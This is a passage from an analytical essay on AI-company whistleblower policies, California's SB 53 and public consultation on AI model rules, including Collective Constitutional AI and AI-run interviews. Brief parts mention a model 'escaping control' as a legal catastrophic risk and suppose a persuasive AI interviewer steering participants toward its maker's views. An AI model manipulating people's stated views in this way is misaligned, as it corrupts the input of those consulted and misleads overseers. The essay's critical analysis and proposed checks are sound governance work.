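| Who examines it | Investigators, typically from compliance, employee relations or security | The compliance team, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or a company policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
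| Timing | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days | No stated deadline |

A tester who thinks a release is dangerous would normally fall in the second column. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. In the policy, OpenAI warns staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

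OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of report differently, because competent people disagree about AI risk and a company could hardly investigate every disagreement. The question about information is also useful. It would have been worth asking about NASA's managers, who had the authority to refuse photographs of Columbia's wing but didn't know how bad the damage was. The process helps a tester less when managers have all the facts and still make a reckless decision. AIWI found no right of appeal in the policy.

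AIWI had criticized the earlier version of OpenAI's policy and discussed it with the company, which said a revision was already under way. AIWI judged that the new policy wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations and was the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. One of AIWI's main complaints had been the role of OpenAI's lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company rather than the employee. The compliance team now coordinates the process, though AIWI couldn't tell how independent that team is.

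Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI reported that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

An officer who knows the policy and the models can probably understand a technical report faster than a human resources department could. But the same officer helps decide whether models go ahead, so an employee who objects to such a decision may be reporting it to someone who approved it. The employee has to judge whether the report is "about" the officer before choosing where to send it.

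Neither company can guarantee anonymity through software alone. OpenAI says it can't use technical data from its anonymous line to identify a reporter. But if only five people saw a test result, a report describing it limits the likely sources to those five. Better evidence often makes its source easier to identify, but a vague report may give investigators too little information.

### What AI company insiders say

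AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers and found that many did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One person quoted in *Call on AI Companies* felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". People who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually worried, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such views are. The interviews do suggest an easy improvement. If a company sent its staff the procedure every year, they wouldn't have to reveal their interest by asking for it.

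The group has also collected 22 cases of people speaking up, after reviewing more than 70. In the six cases where the person is known by name, the insider tried internal channels before going outside, and the company changed something in response. Several cases had little to do with frontier AI. Frances Haugen disclosed documents about harm from Facebook's products, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at the carmaker Tesla. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he is still unemployed.

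In the other 16 cases, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six of these cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. AIWI chose the cases itself and did not ask the companies to confirm any of the public information it used, so we can infer little from the six successes about a typical whistleblower's chances.

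One of the anonymous cases shows how AI can make leaking riskier for the leaker. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and messages, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that appeared in a news article. A company has a legitimate interest in finding people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool could identify someone who leaked evidence of danger.

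A larger survey may give a better picture. AIWI and Coventry University designed an anonymous questionnaire in 2026 for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI doesn't seem to have published the results yet. Respondents needn't name their employer, so the researchers plan to catch impostors with questions that only an insider could answer. Participation is voluntary, so staff with complaints may be overrepresented.

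### What California law adds

An employee who doesn't trust the company may still trust a court. California already forbade employers to punish staff for reporting a breach of the law to the authorities or to a suitable person inside the company. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, details two ways SB 53 extended this protection. SB 53 gave developers new legal duties, so the existing protection also covered employees who reported breaches of those duties. It also protected some staff who warn of a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

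| Who reports | What they report | Does California protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A breach of the law, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| An employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Any other employee | The same danger, where no law is broken | Not clearly |
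| A contractor | Either | Probably not |

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

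The act makes whistleblowers less reliant on trust by imposing duties on companies. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates and report to the board every quarter. A newcomer with no allies can use this channel as easily as a senior manager can. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also credits the act with requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy made no explicit commitment to the monthly updates, the board reports or the notices, though the company may provide them anyway.

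If an employer retaliates, the employee can sue. The act shifts the burden of proof, so an employee who shows that the report contributed to a dismissal doesn't have to disprove every other reason the company offers. The official penalty is much weaker, since California can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

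Outside recipients may also struggle to use what they learn. An employee can report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, but LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law. LawAI also thinks the state needs more specialized expertise. Even sorting tips can be demanding. The SEC received about 24,980 in the 2024 financial year, and Beri and Baker cite a figure of 30 to 50 staff for handling them, which would be at least two tips per person every working day. An AI office would get far fewer, but many would need a specialist to read them.

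#### Did late amendments weaken the act?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who warned of a covered risk. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the final text, amended in early September 2025, covered far fewer people and that several early supporters regretted the change. LawAI notes that frontier developers frequently use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations, so excluding contractors leaves out people who are well placed to find a danger.

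The act can protect whistleblowers before harm occurs, so the Public Press goes too far when it describes the protection as available only afterward. The newspaper's own report notes an exception for people who predict a catastrophe, and LawAI's reading shows that any employee can report a breach of the act's transparency rules without waiting for an injury. One critic told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, but the act requires only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, which is a lower standard than proof. The critic's practical worry remains, because an employee who expects 40 deaths, or 200 deaths in separate incidents, can't be sure of being covered.

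State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that companies had cited the risk of exposing trade secrets and being "dragged in public or in private". He thought that if too many people were protected, some would abuse the protection.

### Trade secrets and dangers that break no law

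The companies' concern has some merit. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a competitor's engineer and learn the competitor's secrets under the cover of whistleblowing. A public warning that describes how to misuse a model could also help people who want to misuse it.

A private report to the government avoids most of these problems. Since 2016, US law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives, and the company releases it anyway. If no law forbids the release, the immunity may not apply. SB 53 may not help either, since conventional explosives aren't among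 the weapons it lists.

Other states use a simpler test. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York, which will apply its existing whistleblower law to AI companies, has a similar standard. The tester with the explosives result would have a good argument under either law, and so would someone who expected 40 deaths. Neither law does much for employees in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

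Even a broad test leaves doubtful cases. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that "public health" might not clearly include newer worries, such as highly persuasive AI systems. A tester who notices such an ability may have no agreed way to measure how dangerous it is. Beri and Baker want a public office to advise people on whether they have reasonable cause to report, which would help testers who can't judge this themselves.

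### Europe and Congress

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group of people than California does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and those who help a whistleblower. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. California does not explicitly protect people who go to the press, even in an emergency. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI. The directive centres on breaches of EU law, though, so a warning about a danger that breaks no law may fall outside it.

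The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate in May 2025 with some support from both parties. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand and pass the protections it was considering. One of those colleagues, Karl Koch, leads AIWI. Koch (2026) also argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings show the risks of self-policing.

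Even with a federal law, the problem of proving retaliation would remain. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Coworkers may keep quiet even if they don't know which account is true. An employee who expects to need the law's protection can make a later dispute easier to settle by seeing a lawyer early and keeping a lawful, dated record of what they reported and to whom.

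## When does consulting affected people change an AI system?

Whistleblowers can report only dangers that someone inside the company has noticed, but people outside it may know of others. Suppose an AI system scores recorded job interviews and marks applicants down for long pauses. An applicant with a stammer could quickly spot the problem, while the engineers who built the system might never think of it. Consultation gathers this knowledge by asking affected people what they want from a system and what worries them about it. Some of these people are users, but others, like the applicant, never chose to deal with the system.

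A consultation consists of six tasks.

| Task | Mainly needs | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to ask | Knowledge of whom the system affects and how to sample them | The right to set the scope, and contacts in groups that no list covers |
| Earn their participation | Relational skill | Money to pay people |
| Elicit their views | Relational skill | Enough technical knowledge to explain the system |
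| Reconcile conflicts | Relational skill if people negotiate, technical skill if they vote | A rule for settling what remains |
| Turn the result into a design or training decision | Decision rights and technical knowledge | Relational skill, to win over the product team |
| Report back | Relational skill and permission to publish | A record that links each change to what people said |

A likeable, well-prepared organizer could do the first four tasks well and still not change the AI system, because the fifth depends on people who may never have met a participant.

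### Whom companies ask, and when

Public bodies and campaign groups recommend consultation for reasons that few companies share. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Of the 29 organizations, 26 wanted consultation to give affected people more power over decisions. Only 11% of survey respondents gave that as a reason for consultation. They more often wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

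The choice of participants followed from these aims. While 28% of respondents said that their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. For affected people who don't use the system, the figures were 32% and 11%. Kallina and colleagues tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group that their system affected, and found no significant difference. But only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the public, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

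Outsiders usually came in late, to try a prototype or test how easy a product was to use. None of the ten interviewees had worked with affected people to decide a system's purpose. Nearly all said their own managers or a customer's managers had decided it. Seven said consultation results might contradict what managers or colleagues already believed, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". That person had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and said managers cared only about the bad press. Staff who report unwelcome findings need the same skills as the internal advocates Duran and colleagues interviewed.

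The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and about three quarters of respondents came from an online research panel. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject. If so, consultation may be even rarer in the industry than in this sample.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found similar problems through interviews with nine practitioners from commercial AI labs and three outside experts, held between September 2022 and January 2023. Most of the practitioners knew the theory of public participation but had little direct experience of it. They said it was expensive, no team was clearly responsible for it and few of their colleagues had ever worked with community groups. Publishing the methods could also give away commercial secrets. Participation was even harder for general-purpose models,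 because nobody could say in advance whom they would affect. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result.

University researchers have fewer commercial worries, but they seldom share decisions either. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 published participatory projects, many of them academic, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Eight involved them in deciding what the system was for, and eight let them influence the model itself, for example by suggesting which information it should use. Most of the projects that asked people for their preferences or values did so only once.

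None of the 80 papers Delgado and colleagues reviewed describes a project that let participants decide against using AI. The review may understate how often participants have this choice, because it covered only papers about the design of AI systems. If a community had talked the designers out of using AI, there would have been no such paper.

### Is a little participation worse than none?

Critics call the worst of this "participation washing". According to Groves and colleagues, the charge is that a company takes work and ideas from people, often from disadvantaged groups, and claims credit for including them without giving them any real influence. One of their interviewees had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and parodied the result as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

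Paying participants properly would answer the complaint about exploitation. It would do nothing about the false impression that affected people had approved the product.

Several researchers who spoke to Delgado and colleagues defended limited consultation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing and that participants have their own lives and can't attend every design meeting. This argument has merit. If blind users spend two hours with a prototype and the company then fixes the buttons their screen readers can't detect, the product is better, even though the users had no vote.

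The defence assumes that the alternative is no consultation. It fails if a company uses the two-hour session as a reason to refuse a longer one, or as evidence to a regulator that it has dealt with the matter. One way to judge a case is to ask what the company would have done if participants had given the opposite answers. The consultation with blind users passes this test easily, because the company would have left the buttons unchanged if the users had found no fault with them. If nobody can name a decision that depended on the answers, the charge of participation washing is fair.

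### From 1,002 Americans to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail, from recruitment to the finished model.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but could not balance the sample by race. The organizers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was a sensible way to get usable answers, but it left out people whom a chatbot might still affect.

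Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organizers supplied 21 example statements and required each person to vote up to 30 times before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers then kept 275 statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant. The training method limited what the public could ask for, because the organizers counted a statement as irrelevant if it could not be carried out by giving the model new rules, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

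Nobody negotiated over the conflicts. A program sorted voters into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The organizers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the rules Anthropic already used for its Claude models. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Neither group's share can exceed 1, so a statement needed support from at least 72.3% of each group.

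*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to call this a kind of rule by the majority. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has the support of about 79% of all voters but scores 0.475 and fails. The smaller group could therefore block a rule it disliked. This protection would not extend to a minority scattered across both groups. If 5% of each group opposed a rule and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily, even if those 5% were the people it would harm.

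The organizers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model picks which of two responses better fits such an instruction, and those choices are used to train the chatbot. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two sets of rules shared about half of their ideas. The public's rules put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

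The two models scored almost the same in tests of general knowledge and mathematics. In a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. However, the public model's answers to political questions were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often, as one might expect after people had asked for impartiality.

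Since only the rules differed, they probably caused these changes. But the experiment compared two sets of rules, and an Anthropic employee could have written the public's set without consulting anyone. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when two rules conflicted. They had no direct measure of how well it followed each rule, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained this way.

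The public model was an experiment, but the research had a small effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic reported in its Claude 3 model card (2024) that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's rules.

### OpenAI's consultation two years later

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Earlier pilots with about 1,000 people led to some changes in it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

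That figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's views. The AI model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that training rather than from the Spec. But OpenAI deliberately chose subjects on which people's views might differ, so agreement on everyday requests could well be higher.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content.

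| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they did | Wrote rules and voted on them | Ranked responses and gave reasons |
| Who chose the subjects | Mostly the participants | OpenAI |
| How views became rules | A voting formula, then light rewording | Researchers and AI models drafted proposals |
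| Who could reject the result | The organizers, under criteria set beforehand | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| What changed | An experimental model, and later one of Claude's rules | The rules for OpenAI's products |

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. Participants judged single conversations, and a person may see no harm in one persuasive political message. The company has to consider what would happen if a customer ordered a million, each aimed at a different voter. But OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misread them. Asking even a hundred participants whether a proposed rule matched their view would have been fairly inexpensive.

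Collective Constitutional AI used a formula to choose the rules for a research model, while OpenAI kept the power to reject proposals that would affect its products. Companies will probably keep that power over real products, because a binding vote could cost them money or produce a dangerous rule. As a compromise, they could promise in advance to respond to every proposal above a certain level of support with either a change or a public explanation.

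Later consultations are harder to trace to a result. OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, that it was still investing in collective alignment. That June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans and listed its recent policy proposals that were "relevant to these findings". Anthropic doesn't say that the survey led to any of the proposals, though they may well suit the public's wishes.

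### Can AI do the talking?

Much of the relational work in a consultation is conversation, and Anthropic has given some of it to Claude. The AI interviewer plans its questions with human researchers, talks with each person for 10 to 15 minutes and adapts to what they say (Anthropic, 2025). In a test with 1,250 professionals, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at five or higher out of seven, and almost all felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well. But the participants came from websites where people do small online jobs, and may have been unusually comfortable with technology. They also knew that an AI was asking them about AI, and no human interviewed a similar group for comparison.

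In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude's users to be interviewed and collected 80,508 interviews in 70 languages. If these took as long as the earlier ones, a human team would have needed about 13,000 to 20,000 hours to conduct them. The interviewer's follow-up questions often brought out things that the first answers had not. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. A questionnaire with fixed answers could easily have missed this.

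Everyone in the larger study already used Claude, so its 80,508 interviews left out people who avoid AI. Anthropic's survey of the general public suggests that this omission matters, since 70% of Americans who didn't use AI worried that it would destroy jobs, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. To include people who don't use AI, somebody has to go where they are and give them a reason to talk.

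Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out representative quotations, which a small team of researchers checked before publication. A human interviewer who misunderstands farmers affects a few dozen interviews, while Claude may repeat a misunderstanding in every interview and again when it sorts the results.

AI can also help people reconcile their views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. People in small groups first wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the most predicted support. Members then criticized it, and the system wrote a revised version.

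More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in these experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the trials don't show that the system would beat a professional. The outcome also had no practical consequences. People may find it easier to accept a fair summary of a disagreement about public policy than a decision that puts them out of work.

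### A persuasive interviewer

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results make it hard to argue that oversight will always need people because machines lack the social skill. But persuasiveness is a danger in a consultation, which is meant to find out what participants think. The manager who wanted "a different answer" had to send an employee back to ask again. A company with a persuasive AI interviewer could get the answer it wanted the first time. This could happen unintentionally if the model had picked up its maker's view of AI.

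Organizers can check whether the interviewer influences people's views by asking for those views before and after the interview, and by randomly assigning some people to a human interviewer or another company's model. If people interviewed by Claude came away noticeably fonder of Anthropic than the others did, the organizers would know that Claude had influenced them. Publishing the transcripts, as Anthropic did with the first 1,250, lets outsiders look for leading questions.

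### Who can make a concession?

Suppose a disability group tells an AI interviewer that a new voice assistant can't understand people with slurred speech, and asks the company to delay the launch. The interviewer can understand the request, sympathize and write an excellent summary, but it can't agree to a delay unless the company has given it that power. A junior employee would be in the same position, so the obstacle is the interviewer's lack of authority, not the fact that it isn't human.

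A company could give an AI some of these rights. It might let an AI interviewer promise that an engineer will examine any fault that ten people report, and that each of them will get an answer within 30 days. The AI could then explain the promise to 80,000 people and send out the answers. Someone at the company would still have to provide the engineer and take the blame if the answers never came. Participants can complain about a named executive to the board or the press, and the executive has a reputation to lose, while the model has nothing comparable at stake.

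Participants have some power because they can walk out and say why. They lose it if a company replaces them with a simulation. Delgado and colleagues describe projects that used stand-ins for participants, including one in which people trained models to make decisions on their behalf because the decisions were too frequent for people to vote on each one. This can work well for small, frequent choices that people have agreed to delegate. But a model of a disability group's preferences can't resign from an advisory panel in protest, and it may become outdated when the group changes its mind.

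Who runs the consultation also matters. In an Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts. When respondents chose up to three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 47% picked making companies legally liable for harm. A better interviewer would do little for people who want the company held to account. An independent organization that ran the consultation and published its findings might win more of their trust, but the company would still need to act on the findings.

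To make companies consult earlier, Kallina and colleagues propose a legal requirement to report, before development starts, how a company agreed on the system's purpose with affected communities. Their survey gives some reason to think this would work, because respondents who consulted people to meet legal requirements ranked compliance among their most important motives. One practitioner in *Going public* expected companies to look for ways around any such rule. Regulators might accept a single workshop held after managers had settled everything, unless they asked which decisions were still open then and who in the room had the authority to change them.
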